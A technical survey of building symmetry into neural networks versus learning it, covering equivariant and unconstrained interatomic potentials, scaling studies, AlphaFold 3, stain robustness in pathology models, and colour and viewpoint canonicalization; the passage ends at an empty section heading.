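A molecule is a point cloud in which each point is an atom of a known element. Chemists want to know the energy of the arrangement and the force on every atom. A program can use the forces to simulate the atoms' motion in tiny time steps (*molecular dynamics*) or to move the atoms into a stable arrangement. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies and forces, but they take so much computation that they are practical only for small systems or short times. Researchers therefore train networks on the results of many such calculations. The trained network is an *interatomic potential*, a function that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms.

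The energy should be invariant to rotation and the forces equivariant. A network that predicts forces in slightly the wrong direction makes an error at every step of a simulation.

### Rotation and energy conservation are separate constraints

Write x for the positions of the atoms, E for the energy, F for the forces and R for a rotation. The two symmetry conditions are

E(Rx) = E(x) and F(Rx) = R F(x).

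The force on an atom is minus the slope of the energy as that atom moves, or F = −∇E. A network with an invariant energy therefore gets equivariant forces without further effort. Taking the slope of both sides of E(Rx) = E(x) gives

Rᵀ∇E(Rx) = ∇E(x), and so ∇E(Rx) = R∇E(x).

Some models output the forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of the energy. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that this makes the models two to three times faster. But the forces may not match the slope of any energy, so a simulated molecule can gain or lose energy without a physical cause.

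Whether forces conserve energy is independent of whether they respect rotational symmetry. Suppose an atom at the point (x, y) feels the force (−y, x), which pushes it anticlockwise around the origin. Rotating the atom's position rotates the force by the same angle, so the force is equivariant. But on one anticlockwise trip around a circle of radius 1, the force does 2π units of work, so the atom returns to its starting point with more energy. The energy x² + 2y², on the other hand, gives the forces (−2x, −4y), which conserve energy but break the symmetry. A quarter turn takes the point (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the energy is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second.

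### Carrying directions through the layers

NequIP and MACE are two widely used equivariant potentials. In both, each atom repeatedly collects messages from its neighbours, and the numbers in those messages change in a known way when the molecule rotates. The simplest are *scalars*, such as distances, which don't change. Vectors are the next simplest, and they rotate with the molecule.

Suppose an atom at the origin has neighbours at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the layer adds up the arrows pointing to them with weights of 1 and ½ that depend only on distance. The sum is (1, 1, 0). After a quarter turn about the vertical axis, the neighbours are at (0, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), and the sum is (−1, 1, 0), which is the old sum turned by 90 degrees. Training can change how the weights depend on distance, but the sum will still turn with the atoms.

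A layer that only adds up vectors loses information. The positions of two neighbours at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) add up to zero, and so do those of two neighbours at (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the layer cannot distinguish the two pairs. If it instead adds up the products of each neighbour's coordinates, the first pair gives 2 for x² and 0 for y², and the second gives 0 for x² and 2 for y². These products are an example of higher-order *tensors*, which describe directions in finer detail. A tensor of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, so one tensor of each order from 0 to 4 makes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 numbers.

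MACE also multiplies such features, so one message can depend on several neighbours at once. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, describe a single mathematical expansion that contains NequIP and many other potentials as special cases. They conclude that the models differ more in their training, nonlinear functions and connections between layers than in which interactions they can represent.

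These layers need a lot of computation because of the multiplication. To combine two sets of tensors equivariantly, a layer multiplies their components in pairs and adds up the products with fixed coefficients. With 25 numbers in each input and in the output, there are 25³ = 15,625 possible terms, although many of the coefficients are zero.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* how a newer equivariant model, eSEN, shortens the calculation. Before combining the features of two atoms, eSEN rotates them so that the line between the atoms lies along a fixed axis. Only 5 of the 25 numbers that describe the line's direction are then nonzero. The layer multiplies in this orientation and rotates the result back, which amounts to a small canonicalization for every pair of neighbouring atoms. Even so, equivariant layers tend to use graphics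 processors less fully than ordinary ones, so a count of their arithmetic operations understates the time they take.

### How many copies it takes to learn a symmetry

PET and Orb are unconstrained models. PET is a transformer in which each token describes one atom and one of its neighbours, and it receives the direction between them as three plain coordinates. During training, the program randomly rotates and reflects each structure and transforms the correct forces to match. Orb's developers have also penalized changes in the output under very small rotations.

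Both models are unconstrained only with respect to rotation. Like almost all current potentials, they build in the symmetries for shifts and reordering the atoms. Bigi and colleagues explain why with a rough estimate of how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assume the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, so the copies have to be about that close together.

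| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (replacing every x by −x) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

For rotation, they consider an atom 4 ångströms from the centre, which can lie anywhere on a sphere, and divide the sphere's area by that of a small square:

4π · 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000.

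This number is probably too low as a count of distinct rotations, because it covers only the directions in which one atom can lie. A rotation can also turn the rest of the structure about the line to that atom, and spacing those turns equally finely multiplies the number by about 250, to 5 million. But a large dataset contains many similar groups of atoms at different orientations, so the training program doesn't have to supply every copy.

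Test-time averaging needs far fewer copies than the 20,000 used for training, because it only has to cancel the error that remains after training. Averaging can match a built-in symmetry exactly for a finite group, as with the points in a ring, but a grid of rotations in space removes only the part of the error that varies slowly with angle. Bigi and colleagues used a coarse grid for their main results on crystals. For molecular dynamics, they recommend giving the structure a new random rotation at every time step, which takes less computation because each step needs only one run of the network. The errors then tend to cancel over time instead of building up in one direction.

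### PET against equivariant models

In a study first released in January 2026, Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model with 190 million weights on SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules and protein fragments, and compared its results with those published for MACE and eSEN. The table gives mean errors for three of the seven groups of test molecules, with energies in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom and forces in meV per ångström.

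| Test molecules | MACE, energy | eSEN, energy | PET, energy | MACE, forces | eSEN, forces | PET, forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubChem molecules | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 14.75 | 4.21 | 3.53 |
| Amino acids in water | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 19.43 | 3.68 | 4.37 |
| Water | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 13.57 | 2.50 | 3.05 |

PET had the lowest energy error in all seven groups in the table and the lowest force error in all but the two with water. MACE was far behind both, so built-in symmetry alone does not determine a model's accuracy.

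To reach this result, PET needed three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, which Bigi and colleagues attribute to PET having to learn the symmetry. Each of PET's passes takes less computation, though, and they infer from the models' running speeds that the two needed about the same amount in total. eSEN's training time is not public.

They also plotted accuracy against running time for simulations of different sizes, and PET offered a better trade-off than MACE or eSEN. They caution that further tuning of the software could change the comparison in either direction.

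The version of PET trained for crystals has 730 million weights. On Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for predicting which hypothetical crystals are stable, PET and eSEN were both right 97.7% of the time. PET had the lowest error in predicting how well crystals conduct heat, 0.119 compared with 0.125 for NequIP and 0.170 for eSEN.

These PET results include averaging over rotations. Without it, accuracy fell only to 97.5% and the heat conduction error did not change. Averaging mattered more for the shapes of the relaxed crystals, where the error rose from 0.060 to 0.070 without it.

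A model may need the extra training to learn rotational symmetry only once. Bigi and colleagues adapted a trained PET model to a dataset less than a thousandth the size of its original training set. This took fewer than a twentieth as many passes through the data as training from scratch, and the error was half as large. They suggest that the model keeps the symmetry it has already learned.

Energy conservation was harder to do without. Bigi and colleagues first trained PET to output forces directly, which is faster, and then fine-tuned it to calculate them from the slope of the energy. In predicting how strongly crystals resist shearing, a preliminary version with direct forces had a mean error of 23.0 gigapascals, compared with 8.7 for the energy-based version. Both versions had learned rotation in the same way. Direct-force models did worse on practical tasks even when their errors on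 test structures were just as low. Bigi and colleagues therefore recommend using them mainly as a first stage of training or alongside a model that conserves energy.

### A rotation test for 64 models

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, October 2026) tested 64 pretrained models on properties that the true energy must have, such as invariance to rotation. The correct results are known in advance, so the tests need no quantum-mechanical calculations.

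The rotation test uses a cluster of 13 atoms of one element. The program calculates its energy and forces, applies eight random rotations, and calculates them again each time. It then finds the mean change in energy, d_E, and the mean difference between the new forces and the rotated old ones, d_F. The score is

S = exp( −( d_E / 0.001 eV + d_F / 0.001 eV/Å ) ).

A perfect model scores 1. Deviations of 0.0002 and 0.0003 give a score of exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and deviations of 0.004 and 0.006 give exp(−10), or 0.00005. Each model's published score is the mean over ten elements.

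A separate test moves one atom along a bond and checks whether the force on it matches the slope of the energy. The table shows both scores for six models.

| Model | Rotation built in | Forces from the energy's slope | Rotation score | Energy conservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0, large | Yes | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | Yes | Yes | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| eSEN, small, direct forces | Yes | No | 0.932 | 0.006 |
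| PET-OAM-XL | No | Yes | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| Orb-v3, conservative | No | Yes | 0.000 | 0.823 |
| Orb-v3, direct forces | No | No | 0.000 | 0.208 |

eSEN with direct forces nearly passes the rotation test and fails the other, while PET does the opposite.

Most models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.9, while every version of PET and Orb scored 0.000. But an equivariant design does not guarantee a high score. The two versions of EquiformerV2, which also uses higher-order tensors, scored 0.05 and 0.02. This may be because the model applies its nonlinear function at a finite set of directions, which makes its equivariance approximate, as with the steerable image filters that used 16 angles. Rounding also lowers scores. MACE and some versions of another model, DPA, can calculate with about 16 significant digits, and the others with about 7, so Hänseroth and Dreßler treat the less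 precise models' scores as lower bounds.

Some models have built-in symmetry for rotations but not reflections. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested this with a crystal whose mirror symmetry rules out a particular shear stress. UMA, a large model from the same research line as eSEN, scored between 0.13 and 0.18. In a long simulation, this false shear stress can slowly tilt the sides of the crystal's repeating cell. Averaging the stresses of the crystal and its inverted copy removes the error but doubles the computation.

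### Whether the remaining error matters

A rotation score of zero may reflect only a small error, because the scale of 0.001 is strict. A printed score of 0.000 means only that the two deviations add up to at least 0.0076 on average. The conservative PET model's mean force error was 0.0135 eV per ångström even on structures from one of its own training sets. A model can therefore fail the rotation test because of an orientation error smaller than its ordinary error. The score also puts no upper limit on the deviation, since it is practically zero whether the deviation is 0.01 or 1.

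PET-OAM-XL did well in the short simulation tests. In three checks of whether the atoms' motion agreed with the temperature, it scored 0.98, 0.93 and 0.96, about the same as a simple formula with exact symmetry. But the simulations lasted only about a picosecond, and Hänseroth and Dreßler say the tests can detect only gross violations.

A model with exact symmetry can still produce an unstable simulation. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a small MACE model on 572 calculations for one material, molybdenum disulfide. The version in which all the weights could change had the lowest force error of three fine-tuned versions and still passed the rotation test exactly. But when they used it to simulate a sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation crashed at step 140. The original model and the two other versions completed all 10,000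 steps. Fine-tuning had damaged parts of the energy function that the new data did not cover, which the symmetry of the layers could not prevent.

Small orientation errors matter most for highly symmetric crystals. If a rotation R about an atom leaves the crystal unchanged, an equivariant model must give that atom a force f with Rf = f. If this holds for rotations about different axes, the force must be zero. An equivariant model therefore keeps the atoms of a perfectly symmetric crystal in place, even if the arrangement is unstable.

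Bigi and colleagues tested PET on titanium in a body-centred cubic arrangement, which is unstable at low temperature. PET's small errors pushed the crystal into a different, locally stable arrangement. The same errors only slightly distorted titanium's stable hexagonal arrangement. Averaging over rotations delayed the collapse of the unstable crystal, while removing the force components that violate the crystal's symmetry prevented it. The collapse went in a physically sensible direction, but it would be a nuisance for anyone studying the symmetric crystal.

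Bigi and colleagues then let 256,963 crystals settle and checked how many kept their original symmetry. At a tolerance of 0.01 ångström, 70% did with the conservative model and 16% with direct forces. At 0.1 ångström, the figures were 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny. Averaging over rotations and reflections raised the direct-force model's 16% to 77%, which suggests that orientation errors caused most of the distortions. Even a tiny distortion can make software misidentify a crystal's symmetry, which it uses to choose the next calculation. They therefore recommend a looser tolerance or averaging, especially with direct forces.

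### AlphaFold 3 gives up built-in symmetry

The best-known move away from equivariant layers was in predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, represented each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. Its *structure module* moved these bodies into place using layers whose results did not depend on how the whole protein was turned.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. It replaced the structure module with a *diffusion module*, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. The module applies ordinary transformer layers to raw coordinates, and the training program randomly rotates and shifts every example.

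Abramson and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, give several reasons for the change. They had found that removing most of the old module's complexity lowered accuracy only modestly. Its rigid bodies and bond angles were also awkward to extend from proteins to molecules in general. The new module worked without built-in invariance or equivariance, so they omitted both to keep the network simple.

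AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading model can do without built-in symmetry, but not how much the symmetry would have helped, because its developers also changed other parts of the network and the training data. Orientation also matters less in this task than in predicting forces, since a protein structure is equally useful whichever way it faces.

### Rigid bodies: the same exponent, half the loss

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2025) cites AlphaFold 3 as a prominent example of this choice and tests it under controlled conditions. In the paper's simulated scenes, 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. A network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts where they will be at the next moment. The direction of gravity is part of the input and rotates with the scene, so the task is exactly equivariant.

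Researchers compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant network that they chose because it otherwise closely resembles a standard one. They limited training to fixed numbers of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹, and tested several model sizes at each limit.

In such experiments, the loss usually follows a power law,

L = F / C^γ,

where C is the training budget. If two networks have the same exponent γ but different values of F, one is better by a constant factor. If their exponents differ, the gap grows or shrinks as the budget increases. Brehmer and colleagues found

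L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer and L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

On these curves, the standard transformer's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant transformer's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The shrinking ratio is not good evidence that the advantage disappears with scale, because the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267). At its rate of improvement, the standard transformer needs about 13 times the computation to halve its loss.

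The advantage in actual training time is less certain. The equivariant transformer performs about ten times as many operations per weight, which the budgets take into account, but these operations are small and use graphics processors inefficiently. Brehmer and colleagues report that training time could differ by up to a factor of ten between two models with the same nominal budget. Unless better software removed it, a slowdown that large would cancel most of the benefit.

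They also varied the amount of data at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations. With little data, the equivariant network performed much better than a standard transformer trained without augmentation. Augmentation with random rotations, shifts and reflections closed this gap when training repeated the data thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still performed better.

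### Force fields: the exponent depends on the network

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh ran a similar study on molecules in October 2025, using 34 million training examples from the OpenMol dataset. They trained four kinds of message-passing network to predict energies and direct forces, usually with one pass through the data. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent γ, since halving the loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the computation.

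| Network | Geometric information in its messages | Exponent γ | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw directions to neighbours | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Tensors up to order 4 | 0.403 | 6 times |

Here the gap grows with scale. According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on a graphics processor, so equivariant layers' less efficient use of hardware did not reverse the result. The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN also persisted on a more varied dataset with metal complexes and biological molecules.

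They tried three ways of helping the unconstrained network, and none improved its exponent:

- Augmentation prevented overfitting when the network trained 100 times on 1% of the data. This restored the exponent of about 0.14, but the gap to eSEN still grew with the budget.
- An additional loss on five rotated copies of each example made training six times as expensive and left the exponent unchanged.
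- Averaging over random rotations at test time lowered the loss slightly, and the benefit had levelled off by about 32 rotations.

### Where the two scaling studies differ

Both studies found that the equivariant network did better at every budget they tested. They disagree about whether the lead grows. Part of the explanation lies in how the loss depends on the number of weights, N, and the amount of training data, D. Both studies fitted

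L = A / N^α + B / D^β,

with a budget C proportional to N times D. The best way to spend a larger budget is to make both terms shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and the rates match when αa = β(1 − a). This gives a = β / (α + β) and

γ = αβ / (α + β).

| Network | α (weights) | β (data) | γ (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies, standard | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
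| Rigid bodies, equivariant | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Molecules, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

With rigid bodies, the equivariant network gained more from additional data but less from additional weights, and the two effects roughly cancelled. With molecules, eSEN gained more from both. The γ values for molecules differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from a different fit.

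The studies also differ on how best to use more computation. According to the rigid-body results, with ten times the computation, the number of weights should double in a standard transformer and grow almost fivefold in an equivariant one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that weights and data should grow about equally for all four networks.

Symmetry alone cannot explain the range of exponents for molecules. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, but their exponents run from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's than to eSEN's. Within eSEN, raising the highest order of the tensors from 2 to 4 improved the exponent, although both versions are equivariant. How finely a network can describe directions therefore seems to matter at least as much as the symmetry itself. Brehmer and colleagues' comparison of two transformers of similar design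 isolates the effect of symmetry better, but it covers only one equivariant network.

The unconstrained network in the molecule study was also simple. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a plain transformer, but it stopped improving early in training. They did not test PET, which applies a transformer within each atom's neighbourhood. Their largest eSEN model had under 4 million weights and their largest unconstrained model had 79 million, while the PET models above had 190 million and 730 million.

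The PET results on SPICE suggest the opposite. The smaller eSEN model had a lower force error than the smaller PET model in six of the seven groups of molecules, but the larger PET model had a lower error than the larger eSEN model in five. Two sizes are too few to fit a power law, and the comparison did not match the models' training budgets. Still, PET, which is unconstrained, overtook the equivariant eSEN as both grew, which would be surprising if the exponents from the molecule study applied to all unconstrained designs.

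## Colour, lighting and viewpoint: transformations without an exact formula

A program can rotate a molecule with an exact formula and reverse the rotation without losing information, but this is rarely possible for changes of colour, lighting and viewpoint. A typical image file stores each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the light becomes 50% stronger, pixels of 180 and 220 should rise to 270 and 330. The file stores both as 255, so darkening the picture afterwards cannot restore the difference between them.

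A change that loses information has no inverse, so it cannot belong to a transformation group. A new viewpoint loses more information than overexposure does. A photograph of a mug from the front may hide its handle, so mugs with and without handles can give the same photograph, and no formula applied to the pixels can calculate the side view. Changing a picture from day to night also depends on things the picture does not contain, such as which lamps will be on.

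Augmentation works best for transformations without an exact formula, because it needs only a program that can produce realistic variants of the training pictures. Equivariant layers need a group of transformations, so their designer has to find one that approximates the real change. Canonicalization has to map all versions of a picture to a single version, which it can do only approximately when some versions lack information that others have.

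### Tissue slides stained by different hospitals

Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue before examining them under a microscope, usually with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the laboratory's procedure and on the scanner that digitises the slide. Differences in shade don't change the diagnosis, but they can mislead a network trained on slides from only one hospital.

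*Stain augmentation* randomly varies the colours of the slides during training. *Stain normalisation* converts every slide to one colour standard, both in training and in use, so it is an approximate canonicalization.

Realistic variation is easiest to produce in terms of absorbed light. If a layer of stain lets through half of the red light, twice as much stain lets through a quarter. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. If I is the light that passes through a point and I₀ is the light without any tissue, then for each colour channel

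−log(I / I₀) = h·a + e·b,

where h and e are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin at that point, and a and b describe how strongly each stain absorbs that colour. The program solves for h and e at every pixel, changes them slightly at random and converts the result back to colours.

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared the two remedies on four tasks. Three involved detecting dividing cells in breast tissue, metastases in lymph nodes, and epithelial cells in the prostate, and the fourth involved sorting colorectal tissue into nine types. All training images came from Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. Eight of the nine external test sets came from other laboratories, and the ninth came from Radboud but was stained and scanned differently. The team trained 760 small convolutional networks,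 five for each combination of task, normalisation and augmentation.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the mean AUC over the nine test sets.

| Normalisation | Rotation and mirroring only | With light stain augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Colour deconvolution | 0.867 | 0.915 |
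| Lookup table | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Style transfer | 0.733 | 0.947 |
| Network trained to remove colour changes | 0.918 | 0.946 |

Colour deconvolution estimates a and b separately for each slide. The lookup table matches a slide's colours to those of a template, using the cell nuclei as a guide. Style transfer uses a network to apply the template's colours. For the last method, Tellez and colleagues heavily distorted the colours of training images and trained a network to restore the originals. Some distortions removed almost all colour, so no exact inverse exists. They suggest that the network learned which colours usually go with which tissue structures.

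Every type of normalisation helped when networks were trained without augmentation, but none improved the mean when augmentation was used. Tellez and colleagues also ranked stain augmentation without normalisation first. The augmentation in the right-hand column also changes shape, sharpness, brightness and contrast, but these changes alone gave a mean of only 0.716, so they cannot explain the gain. On lymph nodes from one hospital, networks trained without the colour changes had an AUC of 0.177, which means they usually scored healthy patches above tumours. Adding light stain augmentation raised the AUC to 0.968.

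Discarding colour worked almost as well. Networks that received greyscale images and trained with changes in brightness and contrast had a mean AUC of 0.939. Colour therefore carries only a little useful information in these tasks.

Normalisation also takes time whenever someone uses the network. For a slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, the four methods took between 22 minutes and 3.6 hours. Stain augmentation adds nothing to the running time, and on new slides from Radboud itself, heavy augmentation lowered performance by less than 1% on average. Tellez and colleagues therefore recommend always using stain augmentation and treating normalisation as optional.

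### Whether pathology foundation models still depend on the hospital

Many newer systems use *foundation models*, large networks pretrained without labels, some on millions of slides. The model converts a patch of tissue into a list of features, and a small classifier trained on those features makes the prediction. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that the pretraining methods capture any difference between images, including technical ones. Even such varied training data may therefore not remove the dependence on the hospital.

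Researchers tested 20 models on slides from 34 medical centres and found that none was fully robust. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital of origin could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

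Features that reveal the hospital are harmful only if the classifier uses them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) provides evidence that classifiers do use them. When the classifiers predicted the wrong cancer type, the errors came from the influence of images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

Kömen and colleagues also measured how robust the features themselves are, using a *robustness index* that is higher when the patches with the most similar features share a tissue type instead of a hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in the original results and tended to be higher for models with more training data. Stain normalisation did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals, even when combined with *batch correction*, which adjusts the features to remove differences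 between hospitals.

Further training of the model itself has worked better. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models to make their features less sensitive to scanners and staining. Every model improved, and the mean robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Midnight-12k's index rose from 0.76 to 0.92, the highest score, while an older model, Phikon, reached only 0.63. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6.

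Filiot and colleagues also examined how one model, Phikon-v2, grouped lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Before fine-tuning, it grouped the patches by hospital, regardless of whether they contained a tumour. Afterwards, it grouped them by whether they contained a tumour, almost regardless of hospital, although the fine-tuning data included none of these five hospitals. Before fine-tuning, patches from the three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two hospitals, which used different scanners, each formed their own. This suggests that the scanner mattered more than the staining in this case, and stain augmentation alone may not reproduce every difference between scanners.

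Large models have still brought some progress. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve of them under eleven realistic types of image change and found them consistently more robust than ordinary convolutional networks. Mid-sized models did as well as larger ones, or better. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, several foundation models performed well under controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set contained a few slides with varied staining.

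How a particular model reacts to a new stain is hard to predict. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested models that predict a genetic feature of colorectal tumours. Performance tended to rise slightly with strong staining and fall slightly with weak staining, but some models showed the opposite pattern. Robustness was only partly related to accuracy, so a hospital cannot assume that the most accurate model will be robust to the local stain.

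### Hue shifts as rotations of colour space

Changes of hue come close to forming a group, although no group describes everything that differs between two laboratories or two lamps. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) treats a change of hue as a rotation. Each pixel's amounts of red, green and blue are the coordinates of a point in a cube, and the greys lie on the diagonal from black to white. Rotating the cube about this diagonal changes every hue by the same angle and leaves the greys unchanged.

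A hue rotation by 120 degrees moves each value to the next channel, so (R, G, B) becomes (B, R, G). The layer applies each filter in three versions, as a group convolution does with quarter turns. A filter that subtracts green from red has the weights (1, −1, 0), and its rotated copies are (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). For the reddish pixel (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the three responses are 0.7, 0.1 and −0.8. The hue rotation turns the pixel into (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), and the responses become −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which is the same list moved along by one place.

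Keeping the responses apart preserves colour information, which matters when colour is part of the answer. Lengyel and colleagues tested this with digits in three colours. The network had to name both the digit and its colour, and some combinations were rare in training. The equivariant network reached 91.4%, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary one. A version that pooled over hues at the end reached only 29.4%, because it could not distinguish the colours.

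The approximation breaks down at other angles. Rotating pure red, (1, 0, 0), by 60 degrees gives (0.67, 0.67, −0.33). A pixel cannot contain a negative amount of blue, so the program has to move the colour back into the cube, and the filter responses no longer match exactly. When Lengyel and colleagues left such values outside the cube in a test, the mismatch disappeared. Rotations by multiples of 120 degrees keep every colour inside the cube.

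Hue rotation also models lighting changes poorly. A warm lamp makes white paper look yellowish, but a rotation about the grey diagonal leaves white unchanged. The method is better suited to objects that come in several colours, such as cars.

Lengyel and colleagues used photographs to compare ordinary and equivariant 18-layer networks with about the same number of weights. They trained some of the networks with random colour changes. They tested the networks on the original pictures and on versions with hues shifted around the whole colour circle.

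| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Equivariant throughout | 68.2% | 33.3% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Equivariant in the first half | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary, augmented | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Equivariant throughout, augmented | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
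| Equivariant in the first half, augmented | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

Augmentation alone improved accuracy on hue-shifted flower images far more than built-in equivariance alone. The equivariant networks were accurate near shifts of 0, 120 and 240 degrees but not in between, and augmentation filled those gaps. The combination worked best on flowers, where colour is especially informative. On ImageNet, making the whole network equivariant lowered accuracy, probably because the network had to be narrower to keep the same number of weights. The fully equivariant network also needed 2.9 times as many arithmetic operations as the ordinary one, and the half-equivariant version needed 2.1 times as many.

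Making the input insensitive to lighting had mixed results. CIConv, a layer that replaces colours with quantities meant to stay constant when the light changes, raised accuracy on colour-shifted flower pictures to 59.0% without augmentation. But it lowered accuracy on the small, unshifted CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.7% to 75.3%. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends the equivariant approach from hue to saturation and brightness. In its tests on digits, hue equivariance helped more with less training data.

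### Searching for the most typical picture

FoCAL, Singhal and colleagues' search for the most typical version of a picture, can handle changes other than rotation because the designer does not have to describe the change as a mathematical group. For colour, it multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different factors. Trying every combination would take too long, so FoCAL uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a smooth curve to the scores so far and then tries the variant with the largest expected improvement. It tests 35 variants per picture for colour and 12 for contrast.

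On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this raised CLIP's accuracy on pictures with altered colours by 9.9 points on average and by nearly 15 for the largest changes. On pictures with altered contrast, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on average and by nearly 12 for the largest changes.

To handle changes in viewpoint, FoCAL needs TRELLIS, a generator that builds a 3D model of an object from a single picture. FoCAL renders the model from up to 60 directions and selects the most typical view. TRELLIS has to generate the side of the object that the picture doesn't show, so two photographs of the same mug may produce different 3D models. Singhal and colleagues therefore claim only approximate invariance for viewpoint.

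In a test on computer models of objects, FoCAL raised accuracy from 12% to 62% on the views of each object that were hardest for the classifier. It also helped on frames from real videos, but a control experiment suggests that much of that gain did not come from choosing a typical view. The table covers frames on which the classifier gave the correct answer a probability below 30%.

| Change to the frame | Accuracy |
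|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Random rotation of the flat picture | 38.8% |
| TRELLIS, always the same viewing direction | 45.9% |
| FoCAL | 49.5% |

The experimenters chose these frames because the classifier did badly on them, so almost any change was likely to help. The full search beat a fixed viewing direction by 3.6 points. Ranking the views mattered more on the computer models, where averaging the classifier's outputs over the ten most typical views gave 84.5%, compared with 76.4% for ten random views and 79.5% for the single most typical one.

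The search is slow. With unoptimised software, it took 1.2 seconds per picture for contrast, 5.2 seconds for colour and 13.3 seconds for viewpoint. Building the 3D model took 45% of the viewpoint time. The colour search needed about 35 times as much arithmetic as one run of CLIP.

### When the unusual version is the correct one

Making an image look more typical can misrepresent the scene. Suppose a green banana has red, green and blue values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying red by 1.6 gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), which is yellow, so a search for the most typical colours may treat an unripe banana as a ripe one under strange light. Similarly, rotating an image of an overturned car until the car is upright helps a classifier to name it but hides the accident.

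Singhal and colleagues measured this problem when they used FoCAL to correct the colours of photographs. Its estimate of the light's colour had a median error of 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 degrees for a specialised method. They explain that FoCAL looks for typical lighting, which need not be neutral. FoCAL did better than assuming that the average colour of a scene is grey, which gave an error of 10 degrees.

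They also generated 2,000 pairs of street scenes by day and by night, and the daytime version got the better FoCAL score in 91% of them. Favouring daytime versions could help a network trained mostly on daytime pictures, although the test did not measure this. It would not help a system that has to tell day from night, for example to decide whether to switch on the headlights.

### Inverting a distortion by diffusion sampling

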